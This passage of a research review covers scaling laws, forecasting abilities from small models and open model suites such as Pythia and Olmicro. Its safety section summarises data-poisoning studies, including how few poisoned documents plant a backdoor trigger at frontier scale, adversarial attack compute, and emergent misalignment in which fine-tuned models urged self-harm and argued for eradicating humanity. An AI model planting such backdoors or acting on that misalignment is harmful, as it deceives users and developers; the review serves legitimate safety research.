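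The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute and a quarter of what the largest Pythia model used. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for Pythia, it would cost about $6,000. The 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, a larger extrapolation than the 64-fold one in Lourie's later tuning experiments.

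These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Bhagia's group excluded two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, as too noisy. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast for the smaller target was off by 17% of the true score. Replacing task loss with loss on C4 web text cut that error to 1.4%, but on MMLU the same replacement raised the error for the larger target from 0.7% to 5.0%. The group could compare the two losses because it had already trained the targets. A researcher forecasting an untrained model could not make that comparison, but could check how much each task's loss varied over the last checkpoints of a small model. Tasks whose loss varied most at the end of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder run also tended to have the largest forecast errors.

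A ladder also requires the target's data and architecture, so an outsider can build one for OLMo 2 but not for Claude or GPT. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained with about 1,300 times less compute than Grok 4.

### Fitting the loss part cheaply

Researchers who build a ladder of models still have to fit a loss formula well on few runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records for 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, forecasting the loss of the largest models in each family from the smaller ones. These laws predict pretraining loss, not test scores.

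They recommend fitting the law to checkpoints from throughout each run, since laws fitted only to the end of training did worse. But for some families, including Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when the fit included every checkpoint and fell to between 4% and 10% when they excluded checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens.

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by up to about 4% in loss, so 4% is a reasonable estimate of the best accuracy to expect from a prediction. The recommended design trains more model sizes rather than repeating one size with several seeds, because each new size helps estimate both the effect of scale and the random variation. Five models is a safe minimum. A single unlucky model can spoil a fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did. Cross-validation, which predicts each small model from the others, did not reveal the problem.

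A group that can train only one model can borrow part of its scaling law from other models. Choshen's group took the two constants that govern model size from a published law for other models and estimated the rest from the checkpoints of a single model in the new family. For OLMo, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For Meta's OPT series, the prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when made from the 8.7-billion-parameter model, and by 15% when made from the 30-billion-parameter one. The borrowed constants therefore suit a modest increase in size, but failed badly on the jump from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters, the only one comparable to the gap between a university group's models and frontier models.

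A 4% error in task loss can produce a large error in the score. In the invented example above, a task loss of 1.04 instead of 1.00 lowers accuracy by 6 points, while a 4% error at a loss of 0.6 lowers it by less than one point.

### Laws from models that others have trained

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did without training. They gathered the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, and looked for a few weighted averages of those scores that would capture most of the differences between models. Three such averages accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within a family, that first average rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This suggested a law in two parts:

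capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β × capability + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants β and α are specific to the task and the same for every family, so a researcher can fit them on models from many developers at once. This gives far more data points than the three to five sizes in a typical family. In the full version, capability is a list of three numbers instead of one.

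"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted its scaling law on the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and forecast the other 30 much more accurately than forecasts from compute alone. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from weaker models. The paper published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and their predictions were still accurate when checked four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is stronger evidence than a held-out set chosen afterwards. Evaluating 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same trends as evaluating all 47, so a group could use this method without any training budget.

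However, the method forecasts a model's result on a new test from its scores on standard benchmarks, so to forecast a model that nobody has built, the researcher must first guess those scores. The data are also observational. Families differ in training data, architecture and date all at once, and a correlation across them cannot separate these causes. Ruan's group notes that its law ignores two other problems. Benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, which raises scores without raising ability, and models within one family may differ in efficiency. The Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, were an obvious outlier. The group adds that the laws don't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining, and that it mostly tested models with simple prompting and not after further fine-tuning.

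### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues claimed that large language models have emergent abilities. On some tasks, scores stay near chance, with no trend, until models reach a certain size, and then rise sharply. If so, researchers could not forecast these abilities from a sweep of small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric can produce the jump. Suppose a model scores only if it gets all five digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Steady progress on digits then looks like a sudden leap on whole answers. A tester who gave credit for each digit would have predicted the rise.

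A related reply is that the original plots had too few points. With only five models spread over many powers of ten in compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With their larger set of models, the scores followed smooth sigmoids, and the researchers could often use models that were only slightly better than chance to forecast where the rise would occur.

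These replies weaken the claim that the jumps are unpredictable in principle, but much of the practical problem remains. According to Lourie and colleagues, some tasks stay "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric, a phrase they take from Rosie Zhao and colleagues. The test format matters too. Bhagia and colleagues note that models cannot answer multiple-choice questions with a letter until they have several billion parameters, so the team scored each option's text instead. And sometimes the strict metric is the one people care about, since a sum with four out of five digits correct is wrong.

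Smoother metrics still give researchers a usable signal below the threshold. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve. Converting that loss into a score is still difficult for such models, because points on the flat lower part of the sigmoid barely constrain L₀, the loss at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. Bhagia's group had this problem with their own ladder and added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilize the fit. So whether a small sweep can forecast an ability depends largely on whether its best models have begun to show it.

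### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern that Ian McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023 as inverse scaling. The same year, Wei and colleagues reported U-shaped scaling, where scores fall and then recover as models get larger.

A researcher can correctly measure the trend across smaller models and still mispredict a larger one. Suppose accuracy is 50% at one billion parameters, 42% at 10 billion and 34% at 100 billion. Accuracy falls 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a straight line on a log scale fits perfectly and gives a forecast of 26% at a trillion. If accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, the true figure might be 60%. This could happen if mid-sized models learn a shortcut that gives wrong answers and larger ones learn when not to use it. More seeds and better tuning would only make the researcher more confident in the slope. A held-out model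 doesn't help either if it is still on the falling side of the curve.

The same thing can happen to a rising trend, and the trend changed direction on some of Gadre's 46 tasks. Lourie's group calls such cases structural breaks, where the function that fits one part of the range does not fit the rest. Researchers would miss a break unless they measured beyond it or had a reason to expect one.

### Equal loss and equal ability

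A researcher may not need to forecast any score to know which of two designs is better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined over 6,000 checkpoints to see what determines a model's task loss at a given pretraining loss. They varied the training data, tokenizer, architecture, size, context length and optimizer settings. The relation between the two losses followed a smooth curve, which shifted a lot when the data changed, little when the architecture or tokenizer changed, and hardly at all with the other changes.

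The clearest evidence comes from pairs of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba has a very different architecture. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
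| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

All four models predict general text about equally well. Swapping the architecture while keeping the same data changes the average task loss by at most 0.16, whereas swapping the data while keeping the same architecture changes it by at least 0.74.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) base their case for small-scale comparisons on this result. When the data is fixed, an architecture that needs less compute to reach each loss also needs less compute to reach each ability, even abilities that nobody could have forecast.

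The argument goes a little beyond its evidence. Mayilvahanan's group measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, although the ladder results suggest that the two correspond closely when the data are fixed. The group also suspects that sharing parameters between a model's input and output layers shifts the curve. Even if equal loss means equal ability, lower loss is not better on every task. Where scaling is inverse, a more efficient architecture reaches the worse score sooner.

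The argument fails outright for comparisons of datasets, because changing the data shifts the curve. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted the curve slightly.

Researchers can also train small models on each dataset and rank the datasets by task score, but this helps only if larger models would rank them the same way. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at one billion. For each benchmark, they measured the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models put in the same order. The ratio of the spread in scores between models to the fluctuation in scores during training was a good guide to a benchmark's reliability (a correlation of 0.79), though neither a wide spread nor a steady score was enough by itself. A group could calculate that ratio from its small runs before trusting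 a ranking. The test stopped at one billion parameters, a size that many university groups could train directly.

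## Size sweeps of safety-relevant behaviour

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model resists manipulation, or whether further training could make it harmful. Safety researchers who want to know how such behaviours change with scale therefore measure them directly in models of different sizes.

### Poisoned pretraining data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the text that a developer will train on. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when a trigger phrase appears in its input, so ordinary tests miss it. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

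Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That share is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so the risk would shrink with scale. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, the risk grows with scale, because the developer collects more text while the attacker's task stays the same size.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how model size and the amount of training data affect poisoning. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team also trained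 the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual data, to separate the effect of data from that of model size. They trained three seeds of each combination, for a total of 72 models.

With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size. A rise above 50 meant noticeably garbled text. An attack with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training tokens, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

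"Near-constant" is a loose description. The experiment shows only that the required number lies between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew 22-fold. If the required number follows a power law in the amount of data, the exponent is at most 0.3, where 0 would mean a fixed count and 1 a fixed share of the data. The true exponent seems to be lower, since models of different sizes began to respond to the trigger after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents during training. These numbers agreed more closely with 500 poisoned documents than with 250.

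By the FLOP formula, the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, twelve times as much as the largest Pythia model, which puts the experiment beyond most university groups. But Souly and colleagues got the same answer from cheaper versions. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from saved checkpoints with a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text it had seen before or between them. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. For this experiment a program that searches for simple formulas returned

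success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so the formula is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

### Poisoning at a fixed dataset size

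Earlier sweeps had given mixed results. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of text, and the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million one. The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reports that the same group found larger models harder to poison with a general-purpose backdoor. Other researchers saw no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Such comparisons used two or three sizes from a single model family.

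In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of three kinds of bad behaviour, they fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. They then measured how much the model's score for that behaviour rose, using another model to assign the scores. They fitted a line to this rise against the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a separate intercept for each family, so the slope comes from comparing sizes within a family.

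| Learned behaviour | Slope, all families | Approximate 95% interval | Slope, Gemma 2 only | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.024 to 0.102 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.007 to 0.073 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.024 | −0.007 to 0.055 | −0.011 | 64% |

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. If the logarithm is natural, the score rises by about 0.15 more for a model with ten times the parameters trained on the same data. The interval for the code backdoor includes zero, so that trend could be due to chance.

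Google's Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight slopes is usually low partly by luck. To correct for this, they pulled the Gemma 2 estimates towards the average of all the families, and the first two slopes stayed clearly negative. They suggest that Google may have trained the smaller versions to imitate a larger model, or that the smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

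A small laboratory could use this design. Each fine-tuning run took three to nine hours on at most four workstation GPUs, so a single four-GPU machine could finish the 360 runs in 45 to 135 days.

Bowen and colleagues found that poisoning had more effect on larger models, while Souly and colleagues found about the same effect at every size, but their sweeps held different things constant. Bowen's group gave every model the same 5,000 examples, so the share and number of poisoned examples were fixed and only model size changed. In Souly's main experiment, the clean data grew along with the model. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text dilutes it, and the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues regard their results as consistent with Bowen's for this reason, although their own tests found the dilution to be weak. The two studies also measured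 different outcomes. Souly's group measured whether the backdoor made models write gibberish, and once the output is complete gibberish, this measure can't show that a larger model learned the backdoor more easily. Bowen's group used a graded harmfulness score, which can keep rising.

### Resistance to attack

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured it on ten Pythia models, which had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers, and on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

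Most of their tasks were yes/no classifications, such as whether an email is spam. Even the smallest Pythia model got 98% of the spam examples right, so they could compare models a thousandfold apart in size on a task that every model could do. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct answer. Otherwise a weak model would have seemed fragile simply because it was often wrong. They ran at least three seeds per classification task.

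Without defensive training, size did not reliably protect models from the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen models varied less with size and showed no clearer pattern.

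The attacker's compute had a much steadier effect. Howe and colleagues fitted

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

where ρ is the success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, as a fraction of what it took to pretrain the model. When ρ is small, it grows roughly as κ^a. If a were 0.5, an attacker would double the success rate by spending four times as much. On most tasks a was smaller for larger models, so extra spending bought the attacker less, but on the two tasks that compare strings of letters it hardly changed, and with one type of attack on spam it was larger. The fractions for Qwen are also less certain, because Alibaba had not published how many tokens it used for each size and Howe's group had to estimate them.

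The defender can use compute too, by training the model on attacked examples with the correct answers. Five rounds of this cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total because each round used more.

Howe's group fixed the attacker's success rate at 2% and plotted the attack compute needed against the defence compute used, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute doubles the attack compute needed. The slope was below 1 at every model size. With a hypothetical slope of 0.7, a defender who used ten times as much compute would force the attacker to use only about five times as much.

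The lines also moved upwards as models grew, so attacks on larger models needed more compute for any given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues infer that if the lines kept rising with model size, defenders of large enough models would eventually have the advantage. It is hard to say how large, because they show the lines in charts without listing slopes and intervals. The forecast also assumes that the defender trained against roughly the right attack. Larger models resisted slightly changed attacks better than small ones did, but no size reliably resisted attacks that had changed a lot.

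The answer can also depend on how much compute the attack uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models were much better protected against an attack that needs a lot of compute, but nearly as vulnerable as the small ones to an attack that needs little. Howe's group had found that larger Qwen chat models resisted better throughout, and credited their safety training. A researcher who tested only the high-compute attack would therefore report that size improves safety, and would miss that it barely matters against the low-compute one.

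### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow bad task.

In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the results of Turner's group and of Anna Soligo and colleagues show that the effect holds across model families and sizes. It appears even when fine-tuning trains only the smallest possible add-on to the model's weights. This is good evidence that researchers can study the effect in small models, but it does not show whether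 the same training makes larger models more misaligned than smaller ones.

It is hard to tell how emergent misalignment changes with model size, partly because of how researchers score it. Most follow Betley's procedure, in which another model grades each answer for alignment and coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score low on alignment. Some studies use fewer than ten questions. The rate can shift substantially with the questions, the grading model and the cut-offs.

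The coherence filter can also flatten a slope. Suppose two fine-tuned models each give 100 answers. The smaller model gives 60 coherent answers, 12 of them misaligned, and the larger gives 95 coherent answers, 19 of them misaligned. The misalignment rate among coherent answers is 20% for both models, but the larger one gave 58% more misaligned answers. Both figures are valid, and a researcher who fits a trend should report both.

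Domingues and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a benchmark to make such comparisons fairer. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested for eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on those subjects was not enough to cause it.

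Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. The overall rate could therefore stay flat as model size increases even if one behaviour became more common and another less common. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination with a single seed, so a difference between any two models could be partly due to chance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to matter. This can differ between families of the same sizes, so a slope measured in one family may not hold in another, as with Gemma 2 and poisoning.

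### Extending flat and rising lines

| Study | Models | Seeds | Result as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 4 sizes of one design, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 3 | flat |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models in 8 families, 1.5 to 72 billion | no number given in the methods | rising overall, falling in Gemma 2 |
| Howe and colleagues, no defensive training | 10 Pythia sizes, 7.6 million to 11.6 billion, and Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | at least 3 on classification | depends on the task |

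Whether a trend is flat or rising, researchers have to extrapolate it a long way to reach frontier scale. By the FLOP formula, Souly's largest model used about as much compute as the largest Pythia model, so Grok 4 used 4.4 orders of magnitude more.

A flat trend is still easier to extend to larger models than a rising one. A rising score with a maximum of 1 must level off at some point, and the researcher has to guess where. If the outcome does not change with size, a straight line and a curve that levels off give the same forecast.

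Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 60 times as many tokens as Souly's largest model. If the number of documents needed for poisoning is constant, 250 would be enough to poison it. With the steepest exponent that the end-of-training results allow, 0.3, the attacker would need about 850. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, it would take 15,000. The first two estimates differ more than threefold, but a thousand documents are as easy to publish as a few hundred, so the practical conclusion is the same.

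Bowen's slope for harmful answers is less useful for forecasting. Extrapolating it from 72 billion to a trillion parameters would add 0.17 to the harmfulness score, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.27. If the trillion-parameter model behaved like Gemma 2, the score would fall by 0.17. So the forecast depends more on which family the new model resembles than on how precisely Bowen's group measured the slope, and extra seeds would not help determine the family.

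A flat line can also be a measurement artifact. If an attack succeeds every time at every size, or fails every time, the results cannot show a trend. Souly and colleagues partly avoided this by including a dose that failed, but more doses between 100 and 250 would have given a better estimate of the slope.

Neither kind of line accounts for changes in how developers train the model. When Souly's group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had a smaller effect.

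Safety training is a bigger change still, and every major commercial model goes through it. Souly and colleagues tested their pretraining backdoors only against a simplified version, in which a short course of fine-tuning on correct behaviour almost completely removed the German-language backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. But Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2024 that backdoors survive safety training more often in larger models. So an attacker may need the same number of documents to plant a backdoor at every model size, but the backdoor may be more likely to last until release in a larger model. Repeating the safety training at each size would test this, and for models of up to 13 billion parameters it would take far less compute than the pretraining did.

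## Open model suites with shared data and checkpoints

Few university groups could pretrain 72 models for one experiment, as Souly and colleagues did, but anyone can download models already trained at several sizes. A model suite is a set of models trained with the same recipe so that researchers can compare them. The most widely used suite is Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023.

### How Pythia works

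Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because no existing model family let them study size and training together. Meta's OPT series ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but Meta kept the training data private and released fewer than ten checkpoints, for only three of the nine sizes. In 2022, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues followed OPT models through training, using checkpoints that other researchers mostly could not get. The GPT-Neo models differed in tokenizer, training code and data order. When training of a BLOOM model broke down, its developers went back and skipped the text that caused the problem, so BLOOM models of different sizes were trained on slightly different data.

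Pythia has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model trained for 143,000 steps on 2,097,152 tokens per step, and the eight models trained on each version of the Pile received the same text in the same order.

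The group saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. They also published a script that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at each step. A researcher can therefore take the checkpoint from step 40,000 and count how often a particular name appeared in its training data up to that point.

The Pythia team gave up some freedom to tune each model so that the sizes would be comparable. For example, many researchers believed that small models need small batches, but all the Pythia models used the same large batch size. The team found no sign of harm, and Pythia models scored about as well as OPT models of the same size.

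Training one set of eight models took 136,070 A100 GPU-hours. The same training would take nearly four years on the four GPUs that the typical academic in the Khandelwal survey has.

### Which causes Pythia can separate

Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same text, so differences in their behavior cannot come from the text. The two sets also let researchers test the effect of duplicate documents at every size. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it started a second pass after about 99,000 steps. Researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after that point to measure the effect of repetition. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that repetition lowered scores on a range of benchmarks.

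The effect of size is harder to isolate, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, which gave the smaller ones far more training per parameter. Comparing the finished 12-billion-parameter model with an early checkpoint of a smaller one can equalize tokens per parameter, but the early checkpoint has not gone through the learning-rate decay of a completed run. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached the largest model's 26 tokens per parameter at about step 15,000, when its learning rate was still about 97% of its peak, whereas the finished 12-billion-parameter model's had fallen to 10%.

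The shape of the network also changes with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the one-billion-parameter model has only 16, each twice as wide. If a behaviour depends on depth, it could weaken between these two sizes, and a researcher could mistake the change for an effect of scale.

Pythia also has only one run per size in each set, so differences between sizes could be due to chance. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the 410-million-parameter model scored 56.7%, while the 6.9-billion model and four other sizes all scored 36.5%. The identical scores suggest that these five models gave much the same answers, and a single run per size can't show whether the 410-million model scored higher by luck. The group decided against repeat runs because 25 seeds per size would have cost about $10 million.

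The shared data order also has a drawback. If all eight models change abruptly at the same step, the cause may be a general stage of learning or something in the text of that batch, and only a run with a different data order could distinguish the two.

Pythia's first release also mistakenly used different training settings for different model sizes. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, but only to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. Three sizes used batches twice as large as the others. The group retrained all the models, replaced the public versions in March 2023 and repeated its analyses, confirming that the changes made no significant difference. It had already renamed the models that January, so the 13-billion model in older work is now called the 12-billion model.

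### Newer suites

PolyPythias, by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, partly makes up for Pythia's single runs by adding nine seeds for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*). Researchers still can't measure how much results vary by seed at a billion parameters or more, where several of Pythia's most interesting findings appear.

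The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released larger fully open models in its OLMo 2 series, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on up to 6 trillion. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists downloadable checkpoints from successive stages of post-training at all four sizes, so researchers can test whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or post-training. But the models are less well matched across sizes than Pythia's. Their names carry dates from November 2024 to April 2025, and the smallest has a post-training checkpoint that the others lack.

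Its successor, Olmo 3, comes in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is too few to test the shape of a scaling trend. It is more useful for studying how models change during training. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announcement, the models come with their data, code, checkpoints and logs. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from three stages of training. In March Ai2 (2026) also released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, for a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 at the same size. Researchers can study sparse models in a similar way. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) covers 56 checkpoints from three sparse model families.

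Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is the closest successor to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many newer small models are more capable but unsuitable for comparing model sizes. *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the technical report, notes that Google and Meta trained the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models partly to imitate larger ones. A difference between two of these small models may therefore come from the larger models they imitated rather than from their sizes.

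| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Pretraining data | Checkpoints | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion tokens at every size | 154 per model | transformer |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, nine extra seeds each | the Pile | throughout training | transformer |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | up to 5 or 6 trillion tokens for the three largest | pretraining and post-training | transformer |
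| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | public | three stages of training, and post-training | transformer |
| Olmicro | 5, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, rising with size | 1,707 in all | four recurrent layers to each attention layer |
| Chinese-Pythia | 5, from 14 million to 1.4 billion | 30 billion tokens of Chinese at every size | 40 per model analysed | transformer |

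Olmicro's recurrent layers carry a fixed-size running summary from token to token, while its attention layers access earlier tokens directly. Some recent large models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, mix the two in a similar way. A finding about attention in Pythia may need retesting in such models.

Ai2 gave each Olmicro size 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, whereas Pythia used the same total number of tokens for every size. Both designs confound size with data, because a larger model gets less data per parameter in Pythia and more total data in Olmicro. To separate the two, a researcher needs several data budgets at each size, as in the 16 models of Bhagia's ladder.

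After pretraining, every Olmicro model trained on another 200 billion tokens, half on curated text and half for handling long inputs. These later stages account for 32% of the smallest model's training tokens but under 4% of the largest's. Researchers comparing the finished models should account for this difference or compare the models at the end of pretraining instead.

Ai2 fitted a straight line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models against the logarithm of model size, and the line predicted the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but the largest model is only about twice the size of the next one, and an average over many tests is easier to predict than a single ability. Scores rose from 27.4 to 56.5 across the suite, about 29 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate they would pass 100 at roughly 80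 billion parameters, so the trend must flatten before then.

By the FLOP formula, training the largest Olmicro model took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 6,000 times less than Grok 4 and four times as much as the largest Pythia model, even though that Pythia model has over four times as many parameters as the Olmicro model.

### Retraining the end of a run

Researchers can make the strongest causal claims from a suite by retraining from a checkpoint with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues did this to test whether pronouns in the training text affect gender bias.

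1. They took four models from the deduplicated set, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.
2. They went back to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, when 7% of training remained.
3. They resumed training on the same text in the same order, but replaced the masculine pronouns with feminine ones.
4. They compared the result with the original model, which had seen the unaltered text.

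For the 1.4-billion model they also went back 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

They used two tests of bias. In their version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence that mentions two occupations and must choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun. An unbiased model would choose the stereotyped pronoun half the time. The altered text lowered this share at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it. This share also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, hardly changed.

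The retrained and original models had the same starting point and the same training data except for the pronouns, so the pronouns almost certainly caused the difference. Comparing two models trained on different datasets could not have shown this, because the datasets would have differed in many other ways. The effect is also notable because it arose late in training, when the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak.

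The size trend is weaker evidence because it comes from four models with one run each, and CrowS-Pairs scores went up and down so much during training that the group could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Replacing nearly all the masculine pronouns is also a much larger change than a developer would probably make.

A small laboratory could use this design. By Khandelwal's timings, a full run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days on four A100s, so the last 7% would take about 12 days. Olmicro makes it easier to start from other points because Ai2 published the optimizer states, which are needed to resume a run exactly, and began each later stage of training with a fresh optimizer. According to *Olmicro*, a researcher can therefore start a new version of the second stage from any pretraining checkpoint.

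### Term frequency and the size at which it matters

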